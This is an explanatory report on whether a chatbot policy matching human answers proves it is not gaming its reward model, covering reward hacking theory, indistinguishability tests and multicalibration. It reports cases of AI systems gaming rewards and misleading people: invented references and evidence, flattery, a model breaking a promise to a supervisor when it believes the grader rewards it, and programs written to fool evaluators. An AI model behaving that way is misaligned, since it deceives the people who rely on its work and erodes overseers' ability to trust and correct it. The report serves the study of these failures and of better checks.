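# Does statistical indistinguishability from human outputs show that a policy is not gaming its reward model?

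## What is claimed when a policy is called indistinguishable from people

Developers commonly train chatbots against a reward model, a neural network that scores how good an answer to a question is. The score stands in for human judgement, which is too slow and costly to collect for every answer during training, and it is sometimes wrong. A chatbot's score can therefore rise because its answers get better, or because it has learned to give answers that the reward model scores too highly. Researchers call exploiting these errors reward hacking, or gaming. One proposed safeguard is to compare the chatbot's answers with answers that people wrote to the same questions. The argument is that if nobody can tell the two apart, the chatbot is only doing what people do, and so it is not gaming the reward model.

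Whether matching human outputs shows that a chatbot is not gaming its reward model depends on the test class, the set of tests used in the comparison. If some of these tests respond to the reward model's errors, a match limits how much the chatbot can have gained from those errors. If none do, the chatbot can match people on every test and still be gaming the reward model.

### The reward model and its errors

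*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect human preferences, typically as pairs of answers in which a rater has marked the better one, and fit a reward model to those choices. Finally, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the language model being trained a policy, meaning a rule that gives a probability to each possible answer to each question.

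The reward model usually rests on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns two scores into the chance that a rater picks answer i over answer j:

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ))

A one-point lead means the rater picks the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and a two-point lead means 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' recorded choices as likely as possible. Those choices are the reward model's only data, and they don't cover most of the answers a policy might produce.

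The reward model's score is the proxy reward, written R̃. The designers want the true reward, R, which they usually cannot compute. The gap e = R̃ − R is the reward-model error, which is positive where the model scores an answer too high. When a policy is strongly optimised for R̃, its score often keeps climbing while quality, measured some other way, peaks and then falls. Lambert calls this over-optimisation. It differs from ordinary overfitting, where a system memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. An over-optimised policy still scores well on new questions, but a higher score no longer means better answers.

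Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage a playful style in an optional "Nerdy" personality. Nobody intended to reward the word itself, but answers containing it tended to score well, so training made it more common. In comparisons of answers to the same problem with and without "goblin" or "gremlin", the signal tended to score the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", but the habit also grew in training samples that lacked the Nerdy instruction.

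Suppose a person has written one answer to each of 10,000 questions, and a policy trained on a reward model answers the same questions. The true reward R and the reward model's score R̃ both run from 0 to 1, and we assume for the sake of the arithmetic that R is known. The human answers average 0.60 on both, while the policy's answers average 0.80 on R̃. The policy could get that 0.80 whether its answers are better or worse than the human ones. If they average 0.75 on R, then 0.15 of the 0.20 gain is real improvement and 0.05 is error in the reward model. If they average 0.50 on R, the whole gain is error and the answers are worse than the human ones.

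### The guessing game

"Indistinguishable" has an exact meaning, taken from cryptography. A fair coin toss decides whether an answer is drawn from the policy or from the reference distribution, here the human answers. A tester sees the question and answer and must name the source. A test is any function that maps the sample to a number, say 1 for "policy" and 0 for "person". Its advantage is the difference between its average on the policy and its average on the reference.

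Suppose the test returns 1 whenever an answer opens by praising the question. It returns 1 on 3,000 of the policy's 10,000 answers and 2,000 of the 10,000 human answers, so its advantage is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10. A tester who relies on it guesses right with probability ½ × 0.30 + ½ × 0.80 = 0.55. For any yes-or-no test, the gain over coin-flipping is half the advantage. *Extreme classification* (2026) shows that even a tester who knew both distributions completely could gain no more than half the total variation distance between them, which is one measure of how far apart two distributions are.

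A policy is ε-indistinguishable from people when no test in the chosen class has an advantage larger than ε. The reward model is also a test, and its advantage on the example policy is 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20. The policy would therefore fail any check that included the reward model and set ε below 0.20.

In practice the tester is often another neural network. The procedure in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) would label the 20,000 answers by source, shuffle them, train a classifier on one part and measure its accuracy on the rest. If the two sources are the same, accuracy stays near 50%. But accuracy near 50% doesn't show that the sources are the same, because the classifier may have been too small, or trained on too little data, to detect a difference.

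The claim that a policy is indistinguishable from people means that no test in a given class has an advantage above a given tolerance, on questions drawn from a given source, for a tester with a given level of access. The claim is incomplete unless it specifies all four. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) includes all four in its definition for programs that predict yes-or-no outcomes, and the definition carries over to policies if questions replace individuals and answers replace outcomes.

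The class of tests matters because a policy can match people on length and vocabulary but differ from them on factual accuracy. The tolerance matters because even at ε = 0.01, a yes-or-no test on 10,000 questions can return yes for 100 more of the policy's answers than of the human answers, and those 100 could be the harmful ones. The source of the questions matters because a match on these 10,000 is little evidence of a match on a kind of question that is not among them.

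Dwork and colleagues describe four levels of access using the example of a medical board that audits a program for estimating patients' chances of surviving five years. At the first level, the board sees only patient files with outcomes, some real and some generated from the program's predictions. At the second, it also sees the prediction for each patient in the sample. At the third, it can query the program about patients it invents, and at the fourth, it can read the code. Similarly, a chatbot's tester might only read a fixed set of answers, or might also see the probability the policy gave each one, ask new questions, or inspect the network. Even if a tester can't distinguish the policy from people by reading answers alone, one with more access might.

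### Three meanings of gaming

The other half of the claim, that the policy "is not gaming its reward model", is just as imprecise. The literature uses the idea of gaming in at least three ways, and a comparison of outputs is much more relevant to some than to others.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking by its results. It occurs when a policy π optimised for the proxy ends up with lower true reward than a base policy, such as the model before reward training or a model of ordinary human behaviour. In symbols, J(π, R) < J(π_base, R), where J is average reward and R is the true reward. The proxy must also correlate positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy visits. Without this condition, optimising R̃ = −R would count as reward hacking, even though R̃ was never a proxy for R.

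In the traffic simulation run by Laidlaw and colleagues, the proxy was average speed, a sensible choice because human drivers with higher average speeds tend to have shorter commutes. Self-driving cars trained to maximise it blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars on the ramp waited indefinitely. In the language-model experiment, the base policy scored 16.37 on the true reward, and a policy trained on the proxy without restraint scored 9.16. The "true" reward was itself a larger and more robust reward model, which the researchers found a policy could also hack with enough optimisation, so the drop is measured only against a better proxy.

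Under this definition, the policy in the running example with a true average of 0.50 is reward hacking, because it falls below the threshold, which is people's average of 0.60. The policy with a true average of 0.75 is not, although a quarter of its gain in score came from error. A comparison of outputs can address this meaning better than the other two, because two policies that give every answer to every question equally often have equal average true rewards, whatever R is.

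A stricter definition looks at the two reward functions and ignores the trained policy. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if switching from one available policy to another would raise the proxy and lower the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the definition by results and notes that it is the less demanding of the two.

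Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room adds 1 to the true reward. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while cleaning the other two rooms earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2. The proxy ranks the worse plan higher, so the pair of rewards is hackable. If the proxy counts both the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks a worse plan above a better one, so the pair is unhackable.

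The proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy tosses a coin and cleans the attic only on heads, and another always cleans the kitchen. The first policy earns 0.5 on both rewards. The second earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so it scores lower than the first on the proxy but higher on the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that hackable proxies are nearly unavoidable. If a set of policies has volume, meaning that it contains every policy near some starting point, then a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. This is because a policy's average reward is the sum of each action's reward multiplied by how often the policy takes that action. If a policy is treated as a point whose coordinates are those frequencies, each reward function rises fastest in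 one fixed direction. Unless the two directions coincide, some small step raises one reward and lowers the other. Considering only almost optimal or almost deterministic policies does not help, because those sets also have volume.

Finite lists of policies do allow exceptions, provided the points do not all lie on one line, a small condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later supplied. But a chatbot samples its words at random, with probabilities that training can adjust by any amount, so it is much closer to the rich case than to a finite list.

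Skalse and colleagues call their definition of hackability arguably too strict, since it counts disagreements between the proxy and the true reward over policies that training would never find. They also stress that a hackable proxy need not end up hacked. Hackability is a property of two reward functions and a set of policies, so no sample of one policy's answers can establish or refute it. The policies that pass an indistinguishability check at some tolerance above zero also form a set with volume, so the proxy will rank some pairs of them the wrong way round. The check can at most limit the loss of true reward from such a mistake.

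In the last sense, a policy games its reward model if it produces its answers because they score well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking and defines it as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The goblins probably do not qualify, because in OpenAI's account rewarded words became more frequent with no sign that the model was keeping track of a grader. Whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one give identical answers, so every test of those answers has an advantage of exactly zero.

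To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what the model believed about the grader and the developer. They took saved versions from the training run of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy further on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other on documents with the roles reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late version from the run broke the promise 87% of the time when taught that the grader rewards completion, and 9% when taught that it rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 over the run. The gap is better evidence than either rate alone, because the documents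 seem to have made honesty more salient in general: both sets pushed the earlier version's rate well below where it started. A tester could not have detected the gap from a fixed set of answers collected where the grader and developer agree.

### People write for graders too

The human answers used for comparison may themselves be written to please a scorer. People who know that someone will score their work adjust it to the scorer. Skalse and colleagues mention universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective and climb the rankings. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this partly to a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. People paid to write model answers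 can also work out that raters may favour agreeable answers, and write accordingly.

The people who opened the 2,000 answers with praise for the question may have done so because reviewers like it. If so, and if the reward model overrates praise, a policy that opens with praise exactly 2,000 times matches them with an advantage of zero and gets the same unearned score.

The reference sometimes includes work by models as well as people. The first stage of OpenAI's training after pre-training uses ideal responses from people or existing models. When OpenAI searched the data from that stage for GPT-5.5, it found many examples that already mentioned goblins and gremlins. A tester who used that data as the reference could have passed a model that often mentioned goblins. Even a perfect match can show only that a policy games its reward model no more than its reference does.

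## Choosing the tests: what the class must contain

If the test class contains the true reward R, a policy that is ε-indistinguishable from people has an average true reward within ε of theirs, because the advantage of R is the difference between the two averages. In the running example, people average 0.60 on R. With ε = 0.01, a policy that passes must average between 0.59 and 0.61, regardless of how its developers trained it or how inaccurately the reward model scores its answers.

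Nobody can put R in the class, because nobody can compute it. But a weaker guarantee holds if R is close to a weighted sum of tests that people can compute, and nobody has to know the weights. Suppose the tests f₁ to fₖ each return a number from 0 to 1, and write

R = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ + r

The residual r is the part of R that the tests miss. Let B be the sum of the weights with their signs ignored, and let ρ be the largest size of r on any answer. The difference in true reward between policy and people is then the sum of each weight times the advantage of its test, plus the difference in the average of r. No advantage is larger than ε, so the weighted sum is at most Bε. Both averages of r lie between −ρ and ρ, so they differ by at most 2ρ. Together:

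|J(policy, R) − J(people, R)| ≤ Bε + 2ρ

B = 3 is plausible when tests overlap, as tests for length and completeness do. With B = 3, ε = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, the bound is 0.03 + 0.20 = 0.23. People average 0.60, so a policy that passes could average anything from 0.37 to 0.83. This range is nearly useless, and almost all of its width comes from the residual. Tightening ε to 0.001 lowers the bound only to 0.203, whereas keeping ε at 0.01 and adding tests that halve the residual lowers it to 0.13. A tester with limited effort should usually improve what the tests cover before tightening the tolerance.

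The worst case requires r to be +0.1 on every human answer and −0.1 on every policy answer. That would be a strange coincidence for a policy chosen at random, but training on a reward model makes it less surprising. If the tests don't measure factual accuracy and the reward model gives high scores to fluent but made-up answers, training makes answers with low r more common.

### From feature matching to adversarial imitation

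The bound is a version of one that Abbeel and Ng proved in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) for machines that learn from an expert's demonstrations. Their example was driving, where a driver trades off speed, following distance, lane changes and much else. They could drive, but they doubted that they could write down the right weights. So they assumed only that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as whether the car has just hit another or is in the middle lane, and that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1.

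For each feature they took the expected total over a run, with later steps counting for less. If the policy's list of totals lies within distance ε of the expert's, its true reward is within ε of the expert's too, whichever weights are the right ones. Their procedure finds such a policy in rounds:

1. Start with any policy.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy so far by the widest margin.
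3. If that margin is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, train a new policy to do as well as possible under those weights, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

At the end, a suitable random mixture of the collected policies matches the expert's totals to within ε. In this report's terms, step 2 searches for the test that best separates the expert from the policies, and step 4 trains a policy to pass it. The weights found along the way need not be the expert's real ones. Abbeel and Ng stress that their guarantee depends on matching the features, not on recovering the reward.

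They also covered the case where the features miss part of the true reward, called the residual. The policy's loss relative to the expert is then at most proportional to the residual's largest size, which is where the 2ρ above comes from.

Adding features requires more data, because the expert's averages are estimated from demonstrations. When each demonstration is a single answer, Abbeel and Ng's formula for a sufficient number is (2k/ε²) × ln(2k/δ), where k is the number of features and δ the accepted chance of failure. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, about 12,000 demonstrations are enough for ten features and about 27,000 for twenty.

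*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) describes this family of methods as training a policy to minimise the expert's largest advantage over it, as measured by any function in a class of tests. In Abbeel and Ng's method, the class contains only weighted sums of hand-picked features. Ho and Ermon proved that when the class contains every possible function, the optimal policy takes each action in each situation exactly as often as the expert does, so the two earn the same expected reward whatever the true reward is.

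That extreme is unusable in practice. A finite set of demonstrations leaves out most of the situations in a large environment, and a policy that matched the sample exactly would have to avoid all of them. Ho and Ermon's method, GAIL, uses a neural network as the test. The network learns to distinguish the expert's steps from the policy's, while the policy learns to make them harder to distinguish. GAIL trained policies for simulated physical control tasks and beat earlier methods by a wide margin, but it has no list of features that a person could read. A designer who picks features by hand can at least argue about whether the true reward is a weighted sum of them, whereas it is much harder to establish which functions a neural network can learn from the data it has.

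Ho and Ermon also warned that a class can be too narrow. If it leaves out the true cost function, a policy can do at least as well as the expert on every function in the class without behaving like the expert. In *Of Moments and Matching*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) show more generally that a learner must perform as well as the expert if it matches the expert's average on every function in a class containing the expert's objective, though in tasks with many steps, small mismatches at each step can add up. They also assume that whenever a test is in the class, its negative is too. Without that assumption, a policy could score far below people on a test and still pass, because only scoring above them would count as a failure.

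The same method works on language models. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, treat each word the model produces as an action and train a discriminator to separate demonstrated answers from the model's own. They show that ordinary fine-tuning on demonstrations also matches distributions, but with a different measure of distance. They also find that naively building a reward model from demonstrations leads to reward hacking, so replacing human preferences with human examples does not remove the problem.

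A tester can't determine from the demonstrations alone which tests to include. Suppose the well-sourced human answers on file are also the long ones. A reward for length and a reward for good sources then fit the data equally well, so the tester can't tell which one the writers cared about. Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this ambiguity persists even with unlimited data, and that a policy trained on a reward that fits the demonstrations can still fail at the task. They propose keeping a whole set of rewards under which the expert does well, and training a policy that does acceptably under all of them. A tester can likewise include both length and sourcing in the class, though a larger class requires more data.

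### A class that contains only the reward model

Developers can always use the reward model itself as a test. If their only test requires the policy's average score to be within 0.01 of people's, the policy can't outscore people by more than that on average, but it can still reach the same score by worse means.

Suppose R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and people answer 6,000 of the 10,000 questions correctly. The reward model scores all the human answers accurately, so people average 0.60 on both R and R̃. The policy answers only 4,000 questions correctly, but it adds convincing fake references to 2,000 of its wrong answers, and the reward model gives each of those a 1. The policy therefore also averages 0.60 on R̃, so the reward model's advantage is exactly zero even though the policy averages 0.40 on R.

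A policy trained hard on the reward model would probably score above 0.60 and fail the check. But developers who know about the check will stop training when the score reaches the human level, or penalise scores above it. Neither step affects how the policy reaches 0.60. Inventing a reference may well be easier for a small model to learn than finding the right answer, in which case the policy will reach 0.60 by inventing references.

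### Testing for the reward model's error

The missing test is the reward-model error e. Since R̃ = R + e for every answer, the same holds for averages, and therefore for differences between averages:

gain in R̃ = gain in R + gain in e

A gain here is the policy's average reward minus people's average reward. If the advantage of e is at most ε, the gains in proxy reward and true reward differ by at most ε. In the example above, e is 1 on the 2,000 answers with invented references and 0 elsewhere, so its advantage is 0.20, which equals the entire hidden loss.

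A test class needs at least this to support a conclusion about gaming. This is a weaker requirement than a match on R, which would also fail any policy that did better than people. Two policies in the previous section both average 0.80 on the reward model, but the advantage of e is 0.05 for the better one and 0.30 for the worse one, so a tolerance of 0.05 passes only the better one. If the class contains both e and R̃, the moment bound also applies. Because R = R̃ − e, the bound has B = 2 and ρ = 0, and the policy's true average is within 2ε of people's.

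Running the decisive test exactly requires computing e for any answer, and a tester who could do that would not need the test. They could subtract e from the reward model's score to get R, and the developers could then train on R, which would leave no error to exploit.

The first of two partial solutions is to approximate e with tests for known errors, which is often easier than approximating quality as a whole. Suppose past audits suggest that the reward model overrates answers with invented references by about 0.3 and answers that open by praising the question by about 0.1, and that these two habits account for its error to within 0.02 on any answer. Invented references appear in 8% of the policy's answers and 1% of people's, an advantage of 0.07. Opening praise has an advantage of 0.10, as before. The policy's gain from error is then about 0.3 × 0.07 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.031, give or take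 0.04. If the policy outscores people by 0.20 on the reward model, the real difference in quality is between 0.13 and 0.21.

The weak point is the claim that two habits account for nearly all of the error. OpenAI could have caught the spread of "goblin" with a simple word count, but someone had to notice the word before thinking to count it. Tests for known errors don't measure new ones, and training on a reward model tends to produce new ones.

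The other way out is to compute R for only a sample of answers, since computing it for every answer produced in training often takes too much work. If e has a standard deviation of 0.2, careful grading of 1,000 answers from the policy and 1,000 from people estimates the policy's advantage with a standard error of about 0.009. Those 2,000 grades are too few to train a large model, but enough to tell an advantage of 0.05 from one of 0.30. The developers have to keep the grades out of training and avoid tuning the policy until it passes, because otherwise the graders become another reward model with its own errors. The grades also have to be accurate, which depends on who the graders are, what they are asked and how long they have.

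### Human judges as tests

A person who reads an answer and gives a verdict is a test, and a pool of judges is a test class. Alan Turing proposed the most famous test of this kind, in which a judge decides which of two conversation partners is human. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), participants held five-minute text conversations with a person and a machine at the same time, then said which was the person. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a humanlike persona.

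People often call this a pass, and in Turing's sense it is, but it doesn't show indistinguishability. If judges could not tell the two apart, they would pick the machine as the human half the time. At a rate of 73%, anyone who reverses the judges' verdicts is right 73% of the time. Assuming that judges don't favour one side of the screen, a test that returns 1 when they pick the partner on the left as the human, and 0 otherwise, averages 0.73 when the machine is on the left and 0.27 when the person is. The advantage is the difference, 0.46, compared with 0.01 in the examples above.

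The table gives this calculation for the other systems, using the rates with and without the persona from *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's account of the study. The third column applies to a tester who knows from earlier conversations whether to trust the judges' verdicts or reverse them.

| System | Judges picked it as the human | Tester is right | Advantage on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
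| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 73% | 0.46 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 64% | 0.28 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% | 0.12 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | 62% | 0.24 |
| ELIZA (a 1960s chatbot) | 23% | 77% | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o | 21% | 79% | 0.58 |

By this measure the persona made GPT-4.5 easier to tell from people, because judges picked it as the human more often than they picked the real person. Only LLaMa with the persona came close to matching people, at 56%, which was not statistically different from 50%. This result illustrates why Swamy and colleagues put the negative of every test in the class. A tester who counted only correct identifications would have given GPT-4.5 its best mark with the persona, when it differed most from people.

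Even an exact 50% would be weak evidence about gaming. Bergen attributes the models' success to their making mistakes like a person's, and he thinks the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. Sounding like a person in a chat has no obvious connection to whether a reward model overrates a policy's answers. The result also depends somewhat on the judges. Undergraduates at the university did slightly better than participants recruited online, possibly because they could ask about campus life.

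A more relevant question for judges is whether an answer is correct. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked judges this about a model's answers from before and after it was trained on a reward meant to reflect human judgement. They chose tasks with known right answers so they could check the judges' verdicts. In the reading task, the model picked one of two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. Thirty-five judges, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own test cases. Each task used 250 questions.

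The researchers trained two versions of the reading model, one on a reward model built from evaluations of similar arguments and the other on a general reward model built from chatbot users' preferences. They trained the programming model to pass each problem's two simplest tests, after finding that their evaluators mostly wrote simple tests. Approval rose by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points for the two reading models and by 14.3 points for programming, while correctness barely changed. The clearest measure is how often evaluators accepted a wrong answer on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

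| Training reward | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators worked at least as hard on the programs after training as before, spending slightly longer (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. But the trained model's programs were harder to read, and the incorrect ones often passed every test an evaluator wrote. In the reading task, the model invented evidence both before and after training, but more convincingly after. When Wen and colleagues instead trained models on correctness, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

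A developer who had used these evaluators as a stand-in for R would have taken the 9.4-point rise in approval for a real gain of the same size and concluded that the reward model's error had not grown. The evaluators' mistakes overlap with the reward model's because it learned from people much like them. A test class made up of such evaluators therefore lacks tests for the outputs where the policy is most likely to be gaming.

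Researchers dispute how often ordinary training has this effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the original code cut the passages off so early that the model could not have worked out the answer in 86 to 88% of cases. The reward models never saw the passages. The policy usually could not find the right answer and was not penalized for wrong ones, so it could improve only by sounding right. When they ran the original code themselves, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

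They then repeated the training with the general reward model, but used a newer language model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, it learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers consider the limited information part of the design, because real judges also have incomplete information. The critique does not mention any repeat of the human study, and it includes a rerun of only one of the three settings.

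The critique seriously weakens the claim that standard training produces misleading models by default, but it does much less to weaken the finding that matters for choosing tests. However the policies came about, experienced readers with the passage in front of them accepted about two-thirds of the trained reading models' wrong answers. Three minutes was too short to check an argument against 5,000 tokens of text, so a tester who gives judges the same task and time limit should expect them to miss the same kinds of errors.

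Models also fabricate when they are rewarded for persuasion itself. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that rewarding language models only for how far they shifted a receiver's beliefs substantially increased misaligned behaviour, because the reward did not distinguish honest from dishonest strategies. Some of the fabrication was deception and some was hallucination, and a judge who sees only the finished argument may be unable to tell which. The models behaved better and became more persuasive when training combined a stronger starting model, explicit guidance on strategy, and a reward that also took account of how the model persuaded.

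## Testing within subgroups and at each reward-model score

A test class can include every relevant feature and still miss gaming if it tests each feature separately. Suppose published sources settle 2,000 of the 10,000 questions, and people cite a source on exactly those. The policy also cites a source in 2,000 answers, but on other questions, where it is unsure and a citation makes the answer look better. A test that returns 1 when an answer cites a source averages 0.20 on both, so its advantage is zero. A test that uses only the questions also has zero advantage, because the policy and people answer the same ones. Only a test that uses the question and answer together can detect the difference. For example, a test that returns 1 when an answer cites a source and published sources settle the question averages 0.20 on people and 0 on the policy.

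The reward model can also fail to detect the difference, as with the invented references in the previous section. If it gives 0.9 to every answer with a citation and 0.6 to every other answer, and people and the policy both cite something in 20% of their answers, both average 0.66 on R̃. But if people's cited answers are right 90% of the time and the policy's only 30%, and both are right on 60% of the rest, people average 0.66 on R and the policy averages 0.54.

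Something similar happens when researchers use language models in place of survey respondents. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), Bisbee and colleagues had ChatGPT adopt the personas of survey respondents and rate how warmly they felt towards various social and political groups. Its average ratings were close to those in the American National Election Study, but its ratings varied less than people's did, and regression coefficients often differed significantly from the survey's. The averages can match when the coefficients don't, because a regression coefficient depends on which respondents give which ratings.

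Overall figures for reward models also hide weaknesses to particular kinds of exploit. *HARVE* (2026) reports how often eight open reward models scored a good answer above a version altered to exploit them. The models' averages ranged from 67.5% to 84.1%, where guessing would give 50%, but every model did poorly on at least one kind of alteration. On hedge stripping, which removes an answer's expressions of doubt, one model preferred the good answer only 21.4% of the time. Training against that model would reward a policy for dropping its hedges.

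### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

The theory of how averages hide errors comes largely from research on algorithmic fairness. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (Hu, Peale and Reingold, 2022) gives the example of a program that predicts who will repay a loan. A minority group makes up 10% of applicants, and 40% of its members would repay. If the program predicts that no one in the group will repay and is right about 99% of everyone else, it is wrong about 40% of the minority but only about 5% of all applicants.

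*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a predictor, meaning any program that assigns probabilities to outcomes, should be accurate on every group in a large collection C. The groups can overlap, and nobody needs to have named them in advance. A computation of limited size only has to be able to pick out each group from the data.

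A reward model fits this framework if we replace each loan applicant with a question and answer, and repayment with a careful grader's verdict, 1 for approval and 0 for disapproval. R is then the probability that the grader approves, and R̃ is the reward model's estimate of it. Multiaccuracy requires the average estimate to be right in every group S in the collection, to within a tolerance α:

|E[R̃ | S] − E[R | S]| ≤ α

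Multicalibration requires this at each score v as well:

|E[R | S and R̃ = v] − v| ≤ α

Graders approve about 70% of the answers that a multicalibrated reward model scores at 0.7. They also approve about 70% of the long answers with that score, the ones with citations, and those in any other group in C. The definition applies to scores rounded to a limited number of values, and it exempts scores that are too rare within a group to check.

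Suppose that on every question, one human writer in five cites a source, often after only skimming it. Graders approve 60% of the cited answers and 85% of the others, so they approve 80% overall. A reward model that gives every answer 0.8 is perfectly calibrated if the only group in C is the set of all answers. If C also includes the group of cited answers, the model fails both standards, because it overrates that group by 0.20.

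A predictor can also be right on average across a group but wrong at every score it gives. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (Dwork, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two people, each with a 50% chance of the outcome, and a predictor that assigns 0 to one and 1 to the other. The average prediction is correct, so the predictor is multiaccurate on the whole population, but each prediction is off by 0.5. A reward model could likewise give 1 to half of all answers and 0 to the rest when graders would approve half of each set. A policy that learned to write only the answers scored 1 would raise its average score from 0.5 to 1, but graders would still approve only half of its answers.

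### The link to indistinguishability

Both standards are forms of indistinguishability, but they compare two sets of verdicts on the same answers. A tester sees questions and answers with either the graders' real verdicts or simulated ones, drawn at random using the reward model's estimates. If the reward model scores an answer 0.8, the simulated verdict is approval with probability 0.8.

*Outcome Indistinguishability*, by Dwork and colleagues, defines four levels of access a tester can have to a predictor. It proves that multiaccuracy corresponds to passing the tests at the lowest level, where the tester does not see the predictions, and that multicalibration corresponds to passing the tests at the next level, where the tester sees them.

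For any group S, consider the test that returns 1 when an answer belongs to S and is approved. In the example where every answer scores 0.8, the test for cited answers averages 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 on the real verdicts and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 on the simulated ones, so its advantage is 0.04. Dividing this by the group's share of all answers, 0.2, gives 0.20, the amount by which the reward model overrates the group. So if every such test has an advantage of at most αγ, where γ is the smallest group's share, the reward model is multiaccurate to within α. To guarantee an error of at most 0.05 on a group that makes up 1% of answers, the tolerance on the advantage has to be 0.0005.

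The converse also holds. Any yes-or-no test defines two groups of answers, those for which it returns 1 if the answer is approved and those for which it returns 1 if the answer is disapproved. If the reward model's average is within ε/2 of the true average on both groups, the test's advantage is at most ε.

For multicalibration, the tests also check whether the score falls in a particular band. Dwork and colleagues prove that a tolerance of α²γ/m is sufficient, where m is the number of bands. With α = 0.05, a smallest group of 20% and ten bands, that is 0.00005, compared with 0.01 for multiaccuracy. The tolerance is so much smaller because the guarantee has to hold even for a score that only a small part of a group receives.

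### Finding and correcting the errors

Dwork and colleagues also give an algorithm that builds a predictor able to pass every test in a class. It extends a method from Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, and for a reward model it works like this:

1. Start by giving every answer a score of ½.
2. For each test, subtract its average on the simulated verdicts from its average on the real ones.
3. If no difference is larger than ε in either direction, stop.
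4. Otherwise, pick a test whose difference is too large. Find the answers on which its result depends on the verdict, and move their scores by half the difference, in the direction that shrinks it. Keep all scores between 0 and 1 and go back to step 2.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that the same kind of correction can start from any existing predictor, instead of from ½, without increasing its squared error. Developers can therefore apply it to a reward model they already have.

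In the example, the reward model starts at 0.8 everywhere. The test for approved cited answers has a difference of −0.04, so the first correction lowers the score of every cited answer to 0.78. The difference is then −0.036, and the next correction lowers the score to 0.762. With a tolerance of ε = 0.01, the test passes after 14 corrections, when cited answers score about 0.65. The matching test for uncited answers passes after three more corrections, which raise their score from 0.80 to about 0.84. The scores stop slightly short of the true rates of 0.60 and 0.85 because the remaining differences are within the tolerance.

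The process always ends because each correction reduces the mean squared distance between the scores and the true probabilities by at least ¾ε². If every score starts at ½, that distance is initially at most ¼, so the process makes at most 1/(3ε²) corrections, or about 3,300 when ε = 0.01.

Grading answers and searching for tests that fail take the most effort. The number of graded answers needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so adding groups requires few extra grades. Tightening the tolerance α has a much larger effect. In the simplest bound from Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, the number of grades grows with 1/(α⁶γ⁶), so halving α multiplies it by 64, although they also prove better bounds. Hu and colleagues show that the number of tests matters less than how flexibly the class of tests can fit arbitrary patterns. A thousand slight variations on a length test therefore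 need far fewer grades than a thousand unrelated tests.

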